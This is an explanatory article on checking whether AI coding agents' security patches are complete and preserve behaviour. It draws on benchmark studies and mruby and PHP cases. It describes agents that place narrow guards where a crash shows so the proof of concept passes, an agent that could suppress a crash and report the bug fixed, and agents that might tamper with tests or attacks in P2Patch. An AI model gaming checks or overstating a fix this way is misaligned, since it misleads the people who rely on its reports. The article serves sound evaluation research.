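# Verifying that an AI-generated patch is complete and has no unintended effects on the rest of a codebase

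## What a patch must achieve and what a check can show

A *patch* is a set of edits to source code meant to remove a defect. Verifying a patch means establishing that it removes the defect and leaves everything else working as before. Programmers have always had to check each other's patches, and now they also have to check patches from *agents*, which are language models that read files, edit code and run commands in a loop until they report that the task is done. An agent typically starts from a failing test or a crash and stops once the test passes or the crash disappears. At that point, part of the defect may remain, or the patch may have broken something that used to work.

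Human patches go wrong in the same two ways. In *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?* (2010), Gu, Barr and colleagues read the histories of reopened bugs in open-source projects and found that bad fixes and their duplicates made up 9% of the 31,201 bugs in the Apache foundation's database. They thought this was an undercount, since bugs are not always reopened after a bad fix. *SoK*, a 2025 survey of automated vulnerability repair by Li, Shezan and colleagues, cites an earlier finding that about 12% of security patches were defective, with 7% not fully removing the vulnerability and 5% introducing a new one.

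### Three obligations

A good patch has to bring about three things:

1. The defect is gone for every input that triggers it, not only for the input in the bug report.
2. The defect is gone at every *instance*, meaning every place in the code where it occurs. Programmers copy code, and the mistakes travel with it.
3. Everything else behaves as before.

A patch is *complete* if it removes every instance of the defect for all inputs that trigger it. It is *behaviour-preserving* if it changes nothing beyond what that removal requires.

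All of this fits into two lines of notation. Let P be the old program, P′ the patched one, and C the set of inputs that trigger the defect in P. Then:

- for every x in C, P′(x) meets the specification, so the program now does what it should have done all along;
- for every x outside C, P′(x) = P(x).

If a defect occurs at n places, and C₁ to Cₙ are the sets of inputs that trigger it at each place, then C is the union of those sets. In theory, then, instances need no separate requirement. In practice they need separate attention, because C usually comes from one report about one place, and that report gives only C₁. Worse, an instance in code that nothing calls yet has no triggering inputs, so no test of the running program can reach it until a programmer adds a call.

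*The bug fix paradox*, a post from the team behind Amazon's coding agent Kiro, makes nearly the same split, between a bug condition C and a postcondition that states what the program must do when C holds. (The post calls the postcondition P, which here already stands for the old program.) The postcondition is needed because the absence of a crash is weak evidence that the bug is fixed. In the post's example, a program crashes when it deletes certain nodes from a binary search tree, a structure that keeps values in sorted order. An agent could wrap the deletion in an error handler that suppresses the crash, then report the bug as fixed. The postcondition rules out that patch by requiring that the deletion not crash, that the node be gone afterwards, and that the tree still be in order.

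Kiro then turns the split into a procedure. The agent first writes tests for inputs inside C and runs them on the unfixed code, where they should fail. Next it records what the unfixed code does on inputs outside C and writes tests that expect the same behaviour; these should pass. A library generates hundreds of random trees for both groups. The agent edits the code only after these steps, then reruns all the tests. If a test from inside C still fails, the agent misidentified the cause, and if a test from outside C starts to fail, the patch has a side effect.

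The idea is much older than coding agents. Gu and colleagues called the two sides *coverage* (how many of the triggering inputs the fix handles) and *disruption* (the new deviations it introduces), and one of their cases shows a problem with each in turn. Rhino, a JavaScript interpreter, lacked support for a special method that should run whenever a script calls a method that does not exist. The first fix failed on coverage because it left out one kind of call, where the programmer had written the comment "no idea what to do if it's a TAIL_CALL". The second fix handled that call too but caused disruption, failing the regression tests. The third fix, made within three months of the first, passed on both counts, and the final patch was fewer than 100 lines long.

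Gu and colleagues measure disruption against an ideal program that always gives the right output, and fall back on the old program and its tests only because nobody has the ideal one. The equation P′(x) = P(x) uses the old program as the standard from the start, which is misleading if that program had unreported bugs outside C. The notation also treats a program as a function from inputs to outputs, so it is poorly suited to describing speed or the order in which parallel threads run. Kiro concedes that its method is weaker for performance problems and race conditions.

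### A buffer with sixteen cells

Suppose a program has a buffer of 16 cells, numbered 0 to 15. Given a request k, a non-negative integer, it writes to cell 2k + 1. It should return an error message if that cell is outside the buffer, but it never checks. Someone reports an attack with k = 9, which overwrites whatever the program keeps at cell 19, past the end of the buffer. An input or short program that triggers a vulnerability, as this request does, is called a *proof of concept* (PoC).

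The largest valid request is k = 7, which lands exactly on cell 15. So C consists of every k from 8 up. Now consider three guards that an agent might put in front of the write:

- **"Proceed only if k is not 9."** The reported attack fails, but k = 8 still writes to cell 17.
- **"Proceed only if k is below 7."** No request can now write past the end. But k = 7, which used to work, gets an error. This is a *regression*: behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it.
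- **"Proceed only if k is below 8."** This is right for the function in question. If a second function does the same arithmetic without a check, the program still has the defect.

Professional vendors also ship patches nearly as narrow as the guard against 9 alone. *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021) examines the 24 zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists) that Google's Project Zero team recorded for 2020. Six were close relatives of flaws already public. According to Stone, vendors often block only the path used in the PoC. Stone therefore counts a patch as complete only if it is both *correct*, leaving no way to exploit the flaw, and *comprehensive*, covering every variant.

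The worst series in that review concerns Internet Explorer's old JavaScript engine. Its garbage collector, which frees memory no longer in use, failed to track certain variables, so attackers could make the browser use memory it had already freed. Attacks through one such variable came to light in December 2018. In September 2019 attackers exploited the same kind of flaw through the arguments of a sorting callback, and Microsoft's patch did not stop even the original proof-of-concept exploit. A further patch in November fixed that flaw and a variant in another callback. In January 2020 the attack returned with a few lines changed so that it referred to an argument by name instead of by position. Google attributed all four exploits to the same attacker.

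Agents tend to write narrow guards. According to Kiro, they add guard clauses and defensive error handling nearly twice as often as humans do, though this figure is for agents in general, not any named model. An engineer would want to know why a value is empty, whereas an agent just adds a check for emptiness. This matters because the *root cause*, the faulty code that makes the failure possible, is often far from where the failure shows. *SoK* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025), another survey of vulnerability repair, therefore distinguishes the lines where a vulnerability resides from the lines that must change to fix it.

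### What each kind of evidence bears on

In software testing, an *oracle* is whatever decides whether a program's behaviour on a given input is right. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, sorts oracles by where they come from. Some are written down as a specification. Others are derived from existing material, such as an earlier version of the program. A third kind is implicit, such as the rule that a program shouldn't crash, which applies to almost any program. When none of these is available, a person has to judge the behaviour.

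The implicit kind takes little effort to apply, which is why much security testing relies on it. *Fuzzing* means generating large numbers of inputs automatically to find ones that make a program fail. Nobody knows the right output for a million random inputs, so in *Program Repair by Fuzzing over Patch and Input Space* (2023) a patched program passes a generated test if it does not crash. A write to cell 17 may overwrite a neighbouring value without crashing the program, so testers compile in a *sanitizer*, instrumentation that reports memory errors as they happen. With a sanitizer, a fuzzer would soon catch the guard against 9. It would still miss the guard "k below 7", which leads to an error message rather than a crash.

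Other checks have blind spots of their own. Against the three flawed patches of the buffer, they fare as follows:

| Evidence | Guard "k is not 9" | Guard "k below 7" | Guard "k below 8", second function still broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build: the code compiles | missed | missed | missed |
| PoC, rerun with k = 9 | missed | missed | missed |
| Regression suite | missed | caught if an old test uses k = 7 | missed |
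| Developer's test | caught if it tries k = 8 | caught if it tries k = 7 | missed, unless it also covers the second function |
| Differential test against the old program, outside C | missed | caught if it tries k = 7 | missed |
| Static analysis | caught if the tool tracks the range of k | missed | caught if the tool looks for the same pattern |
| Proof about this function | caught | caught if the claim includes preservation | missed |
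| Review | depends on the reader | depends on the reader | depends on whether the reader searches |

A patch has to build, but a successful build is not evidence that it meets any of the three obligations. The patch must remove the vulnerability for every triggering input, and the PoC tests this at only one point of C. This is thin evidence, but it is often the only evidence available for a vulnerability. Li and colleagues note that repair systems for ordinary bugs usually have a test suite, while those for vulnerabilities typically start from one PoC.

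The *regression suite*, the tests a project had before the patch, gives evidence about preservation and little else, because a test that passed on the old program does not exercise the defect. A *developer's test* is one that the project's developers added with their fix. Unlike the other tests, it expresses the developers' view of what should happen inside C, and it sometimes checks nearby behaviour as well.

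*Differential testing* runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares their behavior. Comparing the patched program with the old one can only provide evidence about preservation. Comparing it with a *reference patch*, a fix that people have accepted as correct, can expose a wrong guard on either side of the boundary, because the flawed guards and the correct one behave differently at k = 8 and k = 7.

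*Static analysis* examines code for defects without running it. It is the natural automatic check for finding other instances of a fault, since it can search a whole codebase for the same pattern. It is less dependable for checking whether a patch works. Hu and colleagues report many false negatives, which they attribute to the tools' limited rules and the number of paths through a program.

A proof covers all inputs, but only for the claim someone wrote down and the code that claim mentions. Human review can help check all three obligations and whether the specification itself makes sense. It is slow and uneven, but the field still relies on it heavily. In 56 of the 79 papers on automated vulnerability repair that Li and colleagues collected, people checked patches by hand, either as the only validation or alongside other methods.

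### Why no general procedure settles all three

Tests check only a sample of the possible inputs. Testing every value of a single 64-bit number would take about 585 years at a billion tests a second, and if the buffer program took two such numbers instead of one small k, no computer could ever test every input. An experienced tester would choose the sample carefully, starting with k = 7 and k = 8. Still, a passing test is direct evidence only about the inputs it tried, and any conclusion about the rest of C is an inference.

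Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a theorem that sets a harder limit on what a check can show. It applies to any property of what programs compute, as opposed to how their code looks, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property.

No procedure can always tell whether a patch preserves a program's behavior. Let P be a program that returns 0 on every input, and let P′ first run some other program A to its end and then return 0. P′ behaves like P if and only if A eventually stops. So a procedure that could always tell whether P′(x) = P(x) for every x could also tell whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing showed that no procedure can do that.

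The theorem rules out a single procedure that answers correctly for all programs, but a proof about a particular program may still be possible. For the buffer, the inequality 2k + 1 ≤ 15 settles the question for every k. Tools that must handle arbitrary code raise false alarms, miss real defects, or sometimes return no answer.

The obstacle that I would expect to matter most from day to day is neither of these.

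The intended behaviour is rarely on record. Barr and colleagues observe that practitioners seldom write specifications, and that existing ones soon fall out of date. Whether k = 8 should get an error message or a larger buffer cannot be determined from the buffer's code. Both are safe, and choosing between them requires someone who knows what the program is for.

Generating more tests from the program itself cannot fill this gap. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) shows why with a toy calculator whose add function wrongly subtracts whenever the first number is 10. A test generator that treats the program's current output as correct will produce a valid test for 5 and 5, expecting 10. It will also produce a test for 10 and 8 that expects 2, and a correct patch would fail that test.

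Yu and colleagues built a filter that discards any generated test contradicting the hand-written ones, and tried it with the repair system Nopol on 224 real Java bugs. The extra tests helped against regressions for 16 of 19 bugs but had almost no effect on incomplete fixes. The old program is a usable oracle only outside C, since its behavior inside C is wrong by definition.

### Plausible patches before language models

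Research on automatic program repair faced these problems years before language models wrote patches. Early systems made small edits to a faulty program, more or less at random, and kept any version that passed the test suite. Researchers call such a patch *plausible*, and reserve *correct* for one that removes the defect. *Program Repair* (2022), a survey, notes that the plausible patches for a defect are rarely all correct.

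*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the output of three such systems and showed how wide the gap can be between passing tests and being correct. The best known system, GenProg, had reportedly fixed 55 of 105 defects, but the study found correct patches for only 2. For 37 of the 55, none of the reported patches gave the right output even on the tests meant to validate them, because some of the acceptance scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, the conventional signal for "no error". GenProg produced 110 plausible patches, meaning patches that gave the right output on all of those tests, and 104 of them amounted to deleting functionality, by removing a line or block or by inserting an early exit. Some patches in the study introduced new buffer overflows.

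They then built a system called Kali that could only remove functionality, and it found correct patches for 3 defects, one more than GenProg. When they reran GenProg with repaired scripts and added tests that exposed each bad patch, it produced no patches. The better tests stopped the wrong patches, but they could not help GenProg find correct ones outside the small set of edits it could make. An agent built on a language model can write almost any edit, so GenProg's score is weak evidence of how often an agent's patches are correct. But an agent that stops when the tests pass uses the same acceptance rule as GenProg, so at that point its patch is only known to be plausible.

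## A crash fix in mruby: testing variants of the attack and ordinary inputs

mruby is a small implementation of the programming language Ruby. In April 2022 a security researcher reported that one line of Ruby could crash it. The flaw became CVE-2022-1276 (a CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities). Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PATCHBENCH*, use it to show how an agent can stop a crash without repairing the defect behind it.

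mruby runs a program in two stages. A compiler translates the source code into bytecode, a list of simple instructions, and a virtual machine then carries these out. The two must follow the same rule for passing arguments to a method. If a call has 14 arguments or fewer, the compiler puts each one in its own register, a slot that the virtual machine reads from. If it has 15 or more, the compiler packs them all into an array and puts that array in a single register. So when the argument count is 15, the virtual machine treats the first register as an array and unpacks it.

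*Out-of-bounds Read in mrb_get_args* (Wong, 2022) reports a line of code that assigns a value to part of a string. Ruby handles this as a method call whose arguments are everything inside the square brackets, followed by the assigned value. Wong put thirteen zeros and an empty set of keyword arguments in the brackets and assigned 0. That makes 13 + 1 + 1 = 15 arguments, so the compiler should have packed them.

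It failed to pack the values into an array because two of its lines are inconsistent. One sets the limit for positional arguments (the zeros, in this case) at 13 when a keyword argument is present, which correctly leaves room for two more. A later line, which decides whether to pack, tests for 14. With thirteen zeros that test fails, and the fifteen values go into fifteen registers. The virtual machine gets a count of 15, looks for an array in the first register, and treats the number 0 it finds there as an array's address. The sanitizer reported a read at address 0x11, near the start of memory, where the program stores nothing.

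The bug occurs only with exactly 13 positional arguments. With 12, the total is 14 and separate registers are correct, and with 14 the faulty test succeeds, so the compiler packs the arguments. The developers fixed the bug with a commit to the compiler file *codegen.c* that makes the compiler pack at 13 too, because, in the words of the commit message, "we have extra 2 arguments coming".

### A guard where the crash shows

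Along with the error, a sanitizer prints the *stack trace*, the chain of function calls in progress when the program crashed. The trace in Wong's report starts with the function that reads arguments, then lists the string-assignment method that called it, and then the virtual machine's main loop. The compiler function with the wrong constant had finished running before the virtual machine started, so it isn't in the trace, and nobody could find the fault by reading only the functions that are.

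The agent in Shen and colleagues' example put its patch at the top of the trace. The patch adds a guard that checks that the first register holds an array before the virtual machine unpacks it. Wong's attack puts a 0 in that register, so the guard prevents the bad read and the PoC no longer crashes mruby.

But the compiler still produces the wrong bytecode. The virtual machine has several routines that read arguments, and the agent guarded only one. A similar assignment to a slice of an array, instead of a string, still reads out of bounds.

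The guard also fails when the first argument is an array. Suppose someone makes the same fifteen-argument call on a string, but replaces the first zero with the array [0, "x"]. The register now holds an array, so the check passes, and the virtual machine unpacks those two items as though they were the whole argument list. The string method would then receive 0 and "x", which is a valid request to replace the first character with an x. The call should produce an error message because Ruby's slice assignment accepts at most three arguments, but the program changes the string and continues running.

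Calls like this one did not crash mruby before or after the agent's patch. They still belong to C, the set of inputs that trigger the defect, because the same wrong constant affects them. A crash detector can therefore detect only some of the inputs in C here, and the agent's patch fixed only some of those.

### How often agents patch the crash site

The mruby bug comes from SEC-bench, an earlier benchmark of 300 vulnerabilities that accepts a patch once the original PoC stops crashing the program. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passed 97.3% of its tasks when Shen and colleagues ran it with the model GPT-5.6 Sol. In 81% of cases, Codex changed a function on the stack trace. That proves little by itself, since the developers' own fixes were on the trace in roughly 70% of the tasks. But in the 92 tasks where the developers had fixed the bug somewhere else, 64% of Codex's patches changed a function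 on the trace and passed the PoC. A guard on the trace can occasionally be a full repair, so 64% isn't a failure rate, but it does show that Codex has a strong tendency to patch functions on the trace.

A model may also score high on SEC-bench because it saw the bugs and their fixes, which are public, in training. To look for memorised patches, Shen and colleagues built DiffBLEU, which scores a patch's similarity to the developers' fix from 0 to 1. The edited lines, with comments removed and literal values masked, account for 60% of the score, and the structure and data flow of the surrounding code account for the rest. They counted any patch that scored above 0.75 as memorised.

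When three models saw only the vulnerable code, 11% of their patches were above that line on average. When the same models worked as agents with access to the whole repository, the share rose to 25%:

| Model | Model alone | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% (Claude Code) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% (OpenHands) |

Shen and colleagues suspect that the fuller context helps a model recall what it has seen. But many small bugs have one natural fix, and an agent that can read the whole repository may just find it more often. DiffBLEU can't distinguish between these explanations, because the people who labelled patches to calibrate it judged only whether two patches were alike. Either way, a pass rate on old public bugs is doubtful evidence of performance on new ones.

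PatchBench, which Shen and colleagues published in September 2026, is a benchmark of 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects, designed to make both shortcuts useless. They kept a bug only if the developers had fixed it in code that wasn't on the stack trace. They also compared the trace with the chain of calls leading to the fixed code, and required that at most half of the distinct functions across the two appear in both.

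Next they reintroduced each bug into the newest version of its project that could still contain it, by applying the developers' fix in reverse. They renamed variables, rearranged loops and swapped operands around the bug so that the old fix would no longer apply. Finally they wrote a reference patch for each task, starting from the official fix but checking it first. The checks turned out to be necessary, because one commit recorded as the fix for a buffer overflow in the graphics library Skia had only changed how the fuzzer's test program interpreted its input. That change stopped the PoC from working but left the overflow in place.

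On the new tasks, between 0% and 1.4% of patches counted as memorised. Part of that drop is unrelated to memorisation, because about 40% of the patches scored exactly 0 when the agents edited entirely different places from the reference patch.

### How PatchBench tests a patch

The procedure needs three versions of the program: the vulnerable one, the one with the reference patch, and the one with the agent's patch.

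1. **Directed fuzzing.** A fuzzer called ConcFuzz starts from the PoC and runs for ten minutes on the vulnerable program. It follows the path of the attack up to some branch in the code and then departs from it. This produces variants of the attack, along with harmless inputs that pass through the same region.
2. **Undirected fuzzing.** An ordinary fuzzer, the one the project already uses, runs for another ten minutes to reach other parts of the program. It starts from at most ten inputs derived from the PoC.
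3. **Sorting.** Every input runs on the vulnerable and the reference-patched program. Inputs that cause the reported crash in the vulnerable program, but not in the reference-patched one, form the *crashing corpus*. Inputs that cause no sanitizer error in either form the *benign corpus*.
4. **Security check.** The agent's version runs on the whole crashing corpus, and a single sanitizer error fails the patch. The program may refuse these inputs or process them properly.
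5. **Sanitizer check on ordinary inputs.** The agent's version runs on the benign corpus, again without any sanitizer error.
6. **Output comparison.** For each benign input, the agent's version must produce the same output as the reference-patched version. Depending on the program, the output may be decoded values, a parsed object, a return value or the contents of a file. The reference-patched version runs three times beforehand, and any input whose output varies between runs drops out.
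7. **Unit tests.** The agent's version must pass every project test that the reference-patched version passes.

Most of the new attacks come from the directed stage, which found a median of 33 new PoC variants per vulnerability, compared with 4 in the undirected stage. A general fuzzer favors inputs that reach new code, so it tends not to stay near a bug it has already found.

Given suitable inputs, the guard "k is not 9" for the 16-cell buffer would fail at step 4, and "k below 7" would fail at step 6. The agent's patch for mruby would also fail at step 6 if the benign corpus contained a call like the one with [0, "x"]. A correct compiler passes all fifteen arguments along, so its output would differ from the patched compiler's.

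### What eleven agents scored

Shen and colleagues ran eleven agents without web access. Each had a budget of $5 per task, except for one system that runs four sub-agents at once, which had $20. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed for five of the agents and the average for all eleven. "Solved" means that a patch passed every check.

| Agent and model | Original PoC | All crashing inputs | Ordinary behaviour (steps 5 to 7) | Solved |
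|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 70.9 | 59.2 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1 | 81.2 | 70.0 | 58.2 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 68.1 | 56.8 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9 | 61.0 | 64.8 | 44.1 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2 | 70.0 | 56.8 | 42.3 |
| Average of all eleven | 83.1 | 65.9 | 63.4 | 45.3 |

On average, grading by the PoC alone inflates the solve rate by a factor of 1.83. It also misranks the agents. OpenHands with GPT-5 stops nearly as many of the original attacks as the leaders do, yet it solves fewer tasks than OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which stops far fewer of those attacks. The three best systems from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest in automated vulnerability repair, were also tested, and the strongest solved 48.4% of the tasks. By December 2026, newer models had outscored all of these systems.

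A larger budget would not have helped much, since Codex's solve rate levelled off at 61.5% with up to $25 per task. Of the 213 tasks, 67 went unsolved by every agent.

Codex produced 81 patches that stopped the original PoC but failed another check. In 41 of them, it had placed a guard near the crash, and other attacks could bypass it. In the chemistry library RDKit, for example, it enlarged one array just before the point of overflow, but other inputs carried the same bad values into different arrays.

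Other failed patches removed the vulnerability but made the program behave incorrectly. Claude Code repaired an overflow in Assimp, a library that loads 3D models, by rewriting a loop with a new counter, but this changed the number of faces the function returned for the model. Buttercup, one of the contest systems, removed an overflow in the network-analysis library nDPI by deleting the whole block of code that extracts data about encrypted connections. GenProg's patches did much the same a decade earlier. Overly broad guards that reject valid input were less common.

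Output comparison failed the most patches of the three checks on ordinary behaviour. On average, agents passed the sanitizer check 95.7% of the time, the unit tests 79.9%, and output comparison 75.5%. When Shen and colleagues dropped output comparison and kept everything else, the average solve rate rose by 8.1 points. Because a check this strict could reject good patches, they read all 18 of Codex's patches that had failed on output alone and found that none had fixed the vulnerability.

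### Comparing outputs or internal state

An earlier benchmark, AutoPatchBench, compares the internal state of running programs. Meta released it in April 2025 with 136 vulnerabilities found by fuzzing in C and C++ projects. A patch must first pass ten minutes of fuzzing. A debugger then stops both the patched program and a version with the reference patch shortly after the changed code has run, and compares their arguments, return values and local variables.

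Because the agent and the developers may have changed different functions, AutoPatchBench chooses where to stop by tracing the calls leading to each change and finding the deepest function that both chains share. It compares the state just above that function. It runs every input three times to find values that vary at random, and excludes those values along with any field that has "build" or "time" in its name.

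Shen and colleagues object to comparing local state because two programs can behave identically and still differ internally. A correct patch might keep its count in a different variable, or round a buffer up to a larger size, and the comparison would reject it. PatchBench instead compares only the program's final output, so it misses any internal error that doesn't affect that output.

Meta's own figures show that the state comparison also accepts wrong patches. Security experts reviewed 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had passed the fuzzing stage, and judged 5 of them correct. The state comparison accepted all 5, but it also accepted 7 of the 39 wrong ones, so 7 of the 12 patches it accepted were wrong. Five correct patches are too few to answer the objection about rejecting good ones, since a check that wrongly rejected a third of all good patches would still accept five in a row about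 one time in eight.

Some of the wrong acceptances may occur when the tool has little to compare. It counts two programs as equivalent if both time out, and for some bugs the PoC never reached the debugger's breakpoint in the reference-patched program. The comparison still rejected 32 bad patches that fuzzing had missed. In the same study, models produced patches that stopped the crash in about 60% of cases, but only 5% to 11% passed every check. These rates are out of date because the study used models from early 2025 in a simple tool that could change only one function at a time.

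### What the scores leave open

Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which the trace would mislead, so 59.2% is a poor estimate of how often Codex repairs an ordinary bug. *ContraFix* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is more useful for that because its sample doesn't have this filter. Two experienced annotators read every patch from two repair systems that passed SEC-bench's checks, with the patches shuffled and the systems' names removed. They judged 58.2% of 184 accepted patches correct for the paper's own system, running GPT-5-mini, and 31.3% of 150 for the strongest rival, running GPT-5.2. Many patches that pass the checks are therefore incorrect on less selected bugs too, at least for these older models.

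Of the rival system's accepted patches, 54.0% broke valid behaviour, compared with 17.9% of ContraFix's. ContraFix's errors were more often incomplete fixes. One such fix added a guard to a function in the media library GPAC that appends an entry to a table, but not to sibling functions that update the same table. Another ContraFix patch stopped an attack on the image library OpenJPEG by requiring three header fields to be on one line, although the file format allows them to be spread over several.

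PatchBench also accepts some incomplete patches, because twenty minutes of fuzzing misses some inputs. In a manual review, Shen and colleagues found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed every check (about 9 of 126) still left the root cause partly unfixed. Counting these as failures would lower Codex's solve rate from 59% to about 55%.

Bugs like the one in mruby are especially hard to sample because the input is itself a program. Liu and colleagues point out that blindly changing bytes in a structured input mostly produces input the parser rejects long before the vulnerable code runs. A byte-level fuzzer would need luck to turn Wong's line into a valid assignment to an array with the same number of arguments.

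ContraFix has an agent write the variants instead. The agent changes literal values, loop bounds or argument lists while keeping the input valid, and looks for two variants that reach the same line of code, only one of which crashes. For another mruby bug, CVE-2018-12248, the agent found that a call with 62 arguments was safe and a call with 63 ran past the end of the stack. Such a pair shows the boundary between safe and crashing inputs without a reference patch.

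Checks can also be too narrow and fail good patches. Liu and colleagues examined 59 failures on another benchmark, *PatchEval* (2025), and judged 26 of the patches consistent with the developers' fixes. Ten of these failed because old tests still checked for the behaviour from before the fix, and the other 16 because the test environment was broken. In July 2026 the benchmark's maintainers released a revised version covering 230 vulnerabilities, after finding that some PoC tests accepted only one particular fix. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passes 83.9% of the revised version.

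### When there is no reference patch

A new bug has no reference patch, so Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the agent's version with the unpatched program on benign inputs. *DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) presents a tool based on this idea. In the notation of the previous section, the tool tests whether P′(x) = P(x), and treats x as outside C if the old program did not crash on it.

One example comes from OpenSC, software for smart cards. The program looks up a name, gets a number back, and uses it as a position in a table without checking that the table is that long. The lookup function returns 0 when it succeeds, but a wrong patch treats 0 as a failure and refuses every name that the lookup finds. This blocks the attack along with valid requests, yet the patch builds and passes the developers' tests. Testing one valid name exposes the mistake, because the old program creates a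 file for that name and the patched one returns an error.

Sarker and Lahiri tested their approach on patches for memory errors in open-source software. Among patches that wrongly changed behaviour, it raised the share caught from 6% to 64%. The share reached 79% when a language model proposed inputs to reveal those changes, although such a model can also propose inputs that reveal nothing.

The stand-in is unreliable when the old program was wrong without crashing. The developers of OpenSC fixed a condition to stop the program from using memory it had already freed. The edit also made the program report errors it had previously ignored, so the comparison flags a correct patch. Sarker and Lahiri therefore treat a difference as a reason for a developer to review the patch, and the tool supplies an input that shows the difference.

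In mruby, the comparison would accept the agent's patch and flag the developers' fix. The old program does not crash on the fifteen-argument call that begins with [0, "x"], so the call counts as benign. The agent's patch reproduces the old program's wrong answer on that call, while the developers' fix gives a different answer.

### Attacking the patched program

The other substitute is to try variants of the original attack on the patched code. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) starts from a case in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. An archive could contain a file named ../escape.txt, which the library would write outside the target folder. A 2016 fix refused any file whose full path did not begin with the target folder's path. But if the target folder is /tmp/x/target, then /tmp/x/target_EVIL/f passes this check even though it is in a different folder.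 Rerunning the original attack would not have revealed this gap, and more than nine years passed before the developers added the missing path separator to the comparison.

P2Patch, published in October 2026, uses two agents, an exploiter and a patcher. A separate program runs everything and decides the outcome.

- The exploiter receives a description of the flaw and writes an attack that works on the vulnerable program.
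- The patcher edits the code until that attack fails.
- The exploiter then attacks the patched program, looking for a different route to the same vulnerability.
- Each attack that works becomes a permanent requirement. If E is the set of attacks that the patch must block and e is a new one, the set becomes E ∪ {e}. The patcher tries again, for up to four rounds.
- At the end, the final patch faces every attack in the set, followed by the project's regression tests.

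The exploiter could cheat by weakening the program to make it easier to attack, and the patcher could cheat by deleting the attacks, so the supervising program restores any file that an agent was not allowed to change. It also records each attack as *reproduced*, *blocked* or *inconclusive*. A failed build or a test that times out is inconclusive and does not count in the patch's favor, because otherwise breaking the test setup would look like a successful repair.

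Iranmanesh and colleagues ran the system on 101 known vulnerabilities in Java, C and C++, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 for both roles. In 41 runs, the exploiter got past a patch that had already blocked the first attack. They call this an upper bound on the number of distinct bypasses, because there was no automatic check that a new attack wasn't just the old one in a different encoding. With three other models, the bypass rate was between 31% and 47%.

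They tested the final patches with human-written attacks that neither agent had seen. On attacks that the official fix blocks, P2Patch's patches blocked 84.7%, averaged over the 101 vulnerabilities, compared with 78.1% when the same model wrote one patch from the same description. The difference was larger on attacks that still worked after the official fix, as in plexus-utils. P2Patch's patches blocked 62.5% of these and the single patches 42.1%, over the 40 vulnerabilities where such attacks existed. Most of the gain came from a few cases. On attacks that the official fix blocks, 81 of the 101 vulnerabilities showed no difference. P2Patch cost $2.09 per vulnerability, compared with $0.45 for the single patch.

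The exploiter kept finding bypasses in later rounds, and Iranmanesh and colleagues describe the result as "bounded hardening, not proof". The exploiter succeeded about half the time in the third and fourth rounds, though only 15 and 8 runs got that far. Four runs were still producing new attacks when they reached the limit.

Repeated attacks can show that a patch is incomplete, but not whether it has unintended effects. A patch that refuses all input would withstand every attack, so P2Patch relies on regression tests and human reviewers to reject it. When GPT-5.6-luna played both roles, the reviewers rejected 26 patches that had passed every automatic check. An exploiter testing the agent's mruby patch might well find that assigning to an array still crashes the interpreter. It would have no reason to report the call that silently changes a string, because nothing in that call looks like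 an attack.

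## A type fix in PHP: when old tests pass and valid input is refused

PHP's range() function builds a list from one endpoint to another. For example, range(1, 3) returns 1, 2 and 3, and range('A', 'E') returns the letters A to E. In 2024 a user reported that range(9.9, '0'), which should count down from 9.9 towards 0, crashed PHP. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) uses this bug, issue GH-13094, to show that a patch can stop a crash and pass all the project's existing tests, yet still refuse input that the language allows.

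### A sum of type tags

PHP gives every value a numeric type tag: 4 for an integer, 5 for a decimal number, 6 for a string and 7 for an array. If either endpoint has a tag of 6 or more, range() may need to return characters instead of numbers. It should do this only if both endpoints are strings, and the code checked for that by adding the two tags. If the sum was below 12 (twice the string tag), one endpoint was a number, so range() returned numbers.

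But 5 + 7 is also 12. An ordinary string next to 9.9 gives a harmless 5 + 6 = 11, so the reported crash makes sense only if range() gave '0' the tag 7. The surrounding code suggests that range() uses 7, the array tag, internally to mark a one-digit string, which could be either a number or a character. Because the sum was 12, the function treated 9.9 as a string and tried to read text from a meaningless address.

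| Call | Tags | Sum | Old program | Developers' fix | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| range('A', 'E') | 6, 6 | 12 | letters | letters | letters |
| range(9.9, 'z') | 5, 6 | 11 | numbers, with a warning | same | same |
| range(9, '0') | 4, 7 | 11 | numbers | numbers | numbers |
| range(9.9, '0') | 5, 7 | 12 | crash | numbers | error |

(Le and colleagues give the crashing call as range(9.9, []), with a real array. This is probably a slip. Since version 8.3, PHP has rejected arrays here with a type error, a change proposed by Banyard (2023), in *Define proper semantics for range() function*. The release notes for PHP 8.3.3, which the site Linux Compatible reproduces, also name range(9.9, '0').)

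The developers replaced the sum with a direct test of whether either tag is below 6. If so, range() returns numbers. An automatic repair tool left the sum alone and put a guard just before the line that crashes. The guard throws an error if either endpoint is not a string.

Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's old test suite. But with the guard, range(9.9, '0') ends in a fatal error because its first argument is not a string. PHP deliberately accepts a mix of numbers and strings here. Before version 8.3, according to Banyard, range() returned decimals whenever either endpoint was a decimal number. Under the new rules, even range(5, 'z') only triggers a warning.

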